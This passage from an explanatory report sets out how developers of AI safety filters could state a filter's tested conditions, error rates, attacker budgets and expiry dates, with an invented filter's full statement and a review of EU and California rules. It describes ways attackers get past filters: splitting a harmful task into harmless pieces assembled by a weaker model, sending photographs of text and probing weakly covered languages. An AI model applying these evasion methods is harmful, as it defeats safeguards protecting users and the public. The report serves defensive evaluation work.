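There are only two possible labels, so anyone who knows that a verdict is wrong also knows the right one. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a stronger model redo the guard's job, which would be useful but expensive on all traffic. Smaller predictors also helped rank verdicts by how likely they were to be right. With the best ranking for each guard, a developer could accept 38 to 52 percent of verdicts, depending on the guard, with an error rate of 15 percent among them, and send the rest to a stronger check.

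The predicted probabilities were much less reliable than the rankings. Even the best-calibrated predictor was off by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using the probabilities to estimate a guard's accuracy in production, so the miss rate still has to be measured.

### What should end a claim

Monitoring can't detect every change, so a claim also needs conditions that end it. In Eslamimehr's design, a signed record identifies the exact model, prompt, tools and routing that passed the tests, and includes an expiry date. The system goes offline if there is a material change or the record expires, and stays offline until the developer has evaluated it again and obtained new signatures.

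A developer could apply the same idea to individual claims:

| Event | Claims that end | What could restore them |
|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned main model | Rates for trained refusals, probes and the system as a whole | Repeating the tests on the new model |
| New policy | Rates based on labels from the old policy | Relabelling the affected cases and testing again |
| New tool or permission | Claims about agents that can use it | Testing the agent with the tool |
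| New language or medium | Any claim to cover all accepted inputs | Testing the new cells |
| Published jailbreak | Claims about the cost of an attack | A fix, followed by new attacks on the fixed system |
| Expiry date | All remaining claims | Repeating the tests with recent inputs and attacks |

A separate text guard's error rates can still hold after the main model changes if the guard's inputs stay similar. Likewise, the measured rates for other languages still apply when a new language appears. A drift alarm should suspend claims about average error rates until people have labelled a sample. A published jailbreak should end the claim about how much effort an attack takes as soon as the developer learns of it, even if the developer has a month to correct the problem, as it does in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

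The expiry date covers changes that nobody notices, such as new slang or a jailbreak that people trade privately. Setting it takes judgement, but claims about attackers should probably expire sooner than claims about ordinary use, because one new attack method can suddenly make them false.

Ending a claim need not mean switching off the filter, which may still stop most harm. A rule that every change ends every claim could discourage improvements, and with the daily retraining that Clymer and colleagues propose, no claim would last more than a day. The developer could instead repeat a fixed set of tests after each retraining and keep a claim only if the results stay within the stated bounds. The tests would need new cases regularly, or developers could end up tuning the filter to the tests.

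## How the envelope is stated now, and a statement worked through

A developer can withdraw a claim at the right time only if someone wrote down what it covered. Current documents do this unevenly, as three examples show. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers a whole commercial model. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model called LLaDA-Guard. The third, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, is a documentation page from Mozilla.ai, which includes OpenAI's open-weight guard in its software package. OpenAI's own model card is a separate document.

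| Condition | Claude Fable 5.1 | LLaDA-Guard | GPT-OSS-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 16 policy areas, in single requests and conversations | Seven public datasets | Six public safety datasets |
| Languages | Seven, all named | English | None named |
| Media | Text output only | Text, with other media not evaluated | Text |
| Attackers | Hours, requests or call limits for several tests | No guarantee against adaptive jailbreaks | No attacker budget |
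| Agents | Coding, computer use and browser use | No tests | No tests |
| Date or expiry | 1 September 2026, final version of the model | No guarantee under future policies | Version number of the test software |

The last row contains dates and versions, but none of them tells a customer when to stop relying on a figure.

Mozilla.ai's page gives the guard's false-block rate as 10 percent on XSTest and 44 percent on OR-Bench, two public sets of prompts. Customers would have to read the prompts to find out which set is closer to their own traffic. They might not find the right prompts, because the page gives the revision of every dataset as "unspecified". A column headed "Contam.", presumably for overlap between test and training data, is empty. The page is clearer about failures, stating that if the software can't find a verdict in the guard's output, it treats the text as a violation.

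OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes a useful change log. In the month after publication, OpenAI added six entries on three dates. One corrects health scores that a misconfigured test had produced, and another adds results for Astra on newer versions of the alignment tests. OpenAI also warns readers not to compare its scores with those in older cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. A customer who quotes a figure from such a card should therefore include the card's date.

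### Conditions that are easy to leave out

The Fable card shows how much a result can depend on the product around a model. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, both through the API without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) and on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, with a nearly final system prompt. Neither test included the classifiers that Anthropic runs in production.

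| Model | Harmful requests not handled safely, API | Harmful requests not handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |

Fable's failure rate was about eleven times as high on the API as on claude.ai. Fable did better than Opus on claude.ai but worse on the API. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failing answers discouraged drug use while still giving procedural detail. Even so, a company that builds on the API with no safety instructions of its own shouldn't rely on the claude.ai figure. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable behaved appropriately 60 percent of the time on the API and 94 percent on claude.ai, with wide margins of error.

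The amount of reasoning is another such condition. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens there, and capability tests at the highest. Customers therefore know which setting the safety figures describe, which matters because Fu and colleagues found large differences in safe responses between reasoning levels.

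An attacker can also use more than one model. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests attacking Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Its testers didn't get a complete working exploit for any task using Fable alone, but in four sessions they did with help from a weaker model. In three of these, they asked Fable for harmless-looking pieces, such as explanations and small utilities, without revealing the target or the overall aim, and had the weaker model assemble them.

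Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, in which case Fable added little. The word "alone" still matters to the claim. An attacker budget should specify whether the testers could combine the protected model with others, because a filter can check only the pieces that pass through it.

### A good limitation statement

Lek and colleagues state what their test did not cover more clearly than most. They write that their main evaluation used English benchmarks with two labels, safe and unsafe, and that "we do not evaluate multilingual, multimodal, or policy-customized moderation settings". They add that good results on these benchmarks don't guarantee that the guard will withstand every distribution shift, adaptive jailbreak or future policy.

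A company with Swahili-speaking users can learn from the quoted words that the published scores don't apply to those users, which it could not have learned from a vaguer warning that "performance may vary." The statement is also specific to how the researchers tested this guard, which works differently from most. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that gives the better reconstruction.

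The statement has two weaknesses. It appears in an appendix, while the abstract reports the guard's best average rank on seven benchmarks without mentioning English. It also contains no numbers, so readers have to look elsewhere in the paper to see how much performance varies. The guard's F1 averages 85 percent across six datasets but ranges from 75 to 93 percent. On a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a mosquito, the guard wrongly flagged about 12 percent.

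OpenAI attaches a similar warning to one of its results for Astra. It tested whether the model would attack forbidden parts of its test environment and observed no attacks. It explains that the test used only two planted services during unusually hard tasks, and that a rate of zero there doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere. Placing the warning next to the result makes it much harder to quote the result alone.

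### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposes a process for producing such documents. A template of concrete questions accompanies it. The process has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from doing so. The institute recommends adding the threat actors considered and any assumptions made.
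2. List the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, some stop certain people from getting access at all, and some keep the other two kinds effective over time.
3. Gather evidence, such as red-teaming, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks. Outside organisations should either collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can make an adequate safeguard inadequate.
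5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will keep doing so.

For the invented company whose filter blocks help making illegal drugs, the first step might produce this requirement: "The filter must prevent a person without chemistry training, who can spend up to 40 hours and has only chat access, from getting usable instructions." The company could then choose tests that match it. If the requirement didn't describe the person, a test on ordinary requests could seem sufficient.

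The institute describes threat actors and assumptions as a valuable addition to a requirement, but they are essential to a published error rate. The process is meant to work for any threat, so the developer still has to choose which languages, media and uses to include. It also ends in a decision about whether the safeguards are good enough, and a company could make that decision well without telling customers how the safeguards perform under their own conditions.

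Customers need that information because they often build products the developer never tested. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) raised this in comments on draft US guidance, asking the US AI Safety Institute to advise developers on how to tell companies that deploy their models about uncertainty over whether the developers' assessments and safeguards still apply. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of that guidance, suggests that these companies treat the developer's information as a starting point. It also says that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions.

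Practice is still at an early stage. In a technical report on mitigations, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) reported that some developers had begun to explore both structured documentation modelled on safety cases and ways to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an operating envelope, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to give the organisations that deploy these systems instructions stating the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of all three, and providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it.

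The high-risk category includes uses such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. A general chatbot's filter isn't on that list, so these articles would usually apply to a filter only when it is part of a high-risk system. If a company sold a hiring assistant with a filter inside it, the company would have the duty and would need test results from the filter's developer. The Act requires a written agreement under which component suppliers provide necessary information, but exempts most components released under free and open-source licences. A company using a free guard model might therefore have to do the testing itself.

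The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. A developer should take the date from the current consolidated text, since older summaries may give the wrong one.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet separate duties under the Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to make their safeguards robust enough against adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks, and to describe the safeguards and their limitations in a report to the EU's AI Office. These commitments address attackers more directly than Article 13 does, but the full report goes to a regulator, and customers may see only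 a summary.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers both the act and the EU code. Under the act, a company releasing a new frontier model must publish the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

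These items resemble an operating envelope, but they describe the model, and its filter may work in fewer conditions. A company could truthfully list 50 supported languages after testing its filter in only three. The law also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and notes that new laws increasingly include such documents in their reporting requirements. A framework explains how a company intends to manage risk, whereas an envelope statement reports how one filter performed.

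None of these three sets of rules requires a developer to publish a filter's miss rate for each language, medium and type of attacker. Regulators can use US consumer law against a company that publishes an unsupported figure, as the Workado order shows, but the law generally does not require companies to publish a figure.

### A complete statement for an invented filter

Suppose the company with the illegal-drugs policy calls its filter Sandbar 2.1. The filter scores each answer together with the user's request. A different paid writer wrote each harmful test case, and the harmless ones are a random sample of real conversations. The first line of the table describes the baseline, a single English text message from a user who makes no special effort to evade the filter. Each later line changes one condition and keeps the rest the same.

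| Condition | Harmful cases missed | Miss rate | 95% upper bound | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text, one message | 12 of 3,000 | 0.4% | 0.65% | 0.15% |
| Spanish | 9 of 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Swahili, in Latin script | 21 of 300 | 7.0% | 9.9% | 2.2% |
| All other languages, and mixed languages | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Photograph of typed text | 45 of 500 | 9.0% | 11.4% | 1.0% |
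| Other images, audio, video and files | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| One harmful passage in up to 2,000 words | 20 of 400 | 5.0% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Longer texts, or harmful content in scattered pieces | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Conversation of two to eight user turns | 25 of 500 | 5.0% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| Longer conversations | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
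| Agent with web search, up to ten calls | 24 of 600 | 4.0% | 5.6% | Not tested |
| Agents with any other tool | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The rest of the statement covers deliberate attacks and the facts that apply to every line:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 20 people with jailbreaking experience, 40 hours and up to 5,000 attempts each, chat access only, no bans |
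| Success | Usable instructions for at least one of ten drugs, as judged by two chemists |
| Result | 3 of 20 succeeded (15%), with a 95% upper bound of 34% |
| Time to find the fastest jailbreak | 11 hours |
| Time for a novice to repeat it | 5 minutes |
| Attackers who also use other AI models | Not tested |
| Attackers who can see scores or fine-tune the model | Not tested |
| Policy | Version 4, dated 1 September 2026 |
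| Test dates | 5 to 30 October 2026 |
| Labels | Two people labelled each case, and a third decided the 3% on which they disagreed |
| Expected share of harmful requests | 1 in 2,000, at which about 25% of blocks in English text are correct |
| Expiry | 31 January 2027 for results on attackers, 30 April 2027 for the rest |
| Events that end the claims early | Any of 4: a new main model, a new policy, a new tool or a published jailbreak, each for the claims it affects |

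The company could truthfully advertise that Sandbar blocks 99.6 percent of harmful requests, but only for the first line. If 80 percent of a customer's harmful requests were English text messages and 20 percent were photographs of English text, the expected miss rate would be

(0.8 × 0.4%) + (0.2 × 9.0%) = 2.12%,

which is about five times the advertised rate. For users who wrote in Luganda, the statement would give no figure at all.

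The attack results matter even if the miss rate on ordinary English messages is low. If someone published the jailbreak that took 11 hours to find, a novice could repeat it in five minutes.

The statement gives eight upper bounds, seven for miss rates and one for attackers. The chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 40 percent. A company that wanted all eight to hold together would need stricter bounds, as would a company giving rates for many languages.

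### Too many combinations

Sandbar's statement has a serious gap because the company tested Swahili text and photographs of English text, but never photographs of Swahili text. The miss rate for those could be close to the 9 percent for photographs of English text, or it could be 60 percent if the filter reads Swahili badly from images. Adding or multiplying the two known rates wouldn't give a reliable estimate.

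Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A product that accepts 12 languages, three media and three contexts, and has to withstand three levels of attacker, has

12 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 cells.

If the filter misses nothing, 3,000 harmful cases give a 0.1 percent bound for one cell, so the developer would need 972,000 cases to cover all 324 cells. The total work would be larger, because nobody can measure resistance to experts by drawing requests at random. Expert attackers are involved in 108 of the cells, and if 20 experts each spent 40 hours on every one of those cells, the testing would take 86,400 hours.

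Software testers often deal with this problem by testing every pair of conditions at least once. There are 36 pairs of a language and a medium, so the developer needs at least 36 cells, and 36 are enough. Each language appears three times, once with each medium, and the contexts and attackers rotate. The table shows three of the 12 languages. A "copier" is someone who reuses published jailbreaks.

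| Language | Cell with text | Cell with images | Cell with audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Chat, ordinary user | Long document, copier | Agent, expert |
| Spanish | Long document, expert | Agent, ordinary user | Chat, copier |
| Swahili | Agent, copier | Chat, expert | Long document, ordinary user |

In these nine cells, each language appears with every medium, context and attacker, each medium with every context and attacker, and each context with every attacker. The other nine languages can follow the same three patterns or similar ones. At 3,000 cases per cell, the total falls to 108,000 cases. Only 12 cells involve experts, so expert work falls to 9,600 hours.

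Testing only enough cells to cover every pair leaves most three-way combinations untested. The product has 351 of them, counting each choice of three conditions, such as Swahili, images and agents. A set of 36 cells that covers every pair can include at most 135, which leaves at least 216 untested. In the table, Swahili images appear only in a chat, so this test would miss a failure that occurs only when an agent reads Swahili text from a screenshot.

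A failure in one of these cells is also hard to explain. If Sandbar did badly on Swahili images sent by experts in a chat, the cause could be the language, the medium, the attacker or some combination. The developer would need to change one condition at a time to find out. Pairwise testing is good for finding conditions that need more work, but 36 results don't support a claim about all 324 cells.

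Developers can do better by testing some cells more than others. They could use 300 cases in cells where a 1 percent bound is precise enough, and 3,000 for the most severe harms and the busiest parts of the product. They should also test combinations of the conditions that did worst individually, since an attacker can combine them too. For Sandbar, the company should test photographs of Swahili text next. It should list as untested every cell it leaves out, even if the results in nearby cells are good.

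### Whether the details help attackers

An attacker who reads that photographs get past a filter 9 percent of the time learns to send photographs. The objection is serious, particularly for filters against help with weapons, where a single success could matter. A list of untested languages and tools would also help an attacker.

The advantage of secrecy is often small, though, because attackers can run their own tests. Suppose an attacker looks for a weak language among 12 by sending 20 harmful requests in each. If the filter misses 7 percent of harmful Swahili requests and attempts are independent, the attacker has a 77 percent chance of getting at least one through in Swahili. Keeping the rate secret only makes the attacker send 240 requests, which a script can do in minutes. Secrecy helps more if the company bans accounts after 20 blocked requests, because the attacker would then need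 about a dozen accounts.

Customers lose more from secrecy. An honest company with many Swahili-speaking users can't repeat the developer's tests cheaply and may have no harmful test requests in Swahili. If it isn't told about the weakness, it won't know to add a second check or restrict the use of photographs.

The developer can publish error rates without publishing all the details behind them. Successful jailbreaks, the exact boundary between allowed and forbidden requests, and the classifier's threshold would help an attacker much more than a miss rate would, and customers rarely need them. For the most serious harms, a developer might also delay publishing a weakness until it has fixed it, as long as it stops advertising the affected claim in the meantime.

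Existing rules allow this division. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the complete version for five years. The UK institute recommends showing the full justification to relevant outside parties and suggests posting a version publicly, redacted if necessary.

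### Whether anyone will read it

Anthropic's card for Fable is more than 200 pages long, and few customers will read all of it to find the seven languages in one test. Sandbar's statement is far shorter, yet many buyers would still look only at the 0.4 percent. OpenAI puts a short overview in front of its card for Astra and directs readers to the full version for details. The overview makes the main points easy to find, but a summary can omit the conditions under which a figure holds.

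A public summary should therefore keep each figure in the same sentence as its conditions, include the worst result as well as the best, and name the most important things that the developer didn't test. For Sandbar it could be as short as this:

> Sandbar 2.1 blocks help with making illegal drugs. In October 2026 it missed 0.4 percent of harmful English text messages and 9 percent of harmful English photographs, our worst result. Three of 20 skilled attackers got past it within 40 hours. We have not tested audio, files, or languages other than English, Spanish and Swahili. These results expire between January and April 2027.

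The company would also give customers the two longer tables. It could publish them in a machine-readable form, so that a customer's program could raise a warning when a user writes in an untested language or attaches an untested kind of file. The warning would work even if nobody at the customer's company had read the statement.

Auditors need a fuller version that contains the test cases, the labels, the successful jailbreaks and the results that the company left out of the public summary. They could rerun a random selection of lines and check whether the company had dropped any unfavourable tests. Without this check, a company could follow the format and still publish only the cells where its filter did well.
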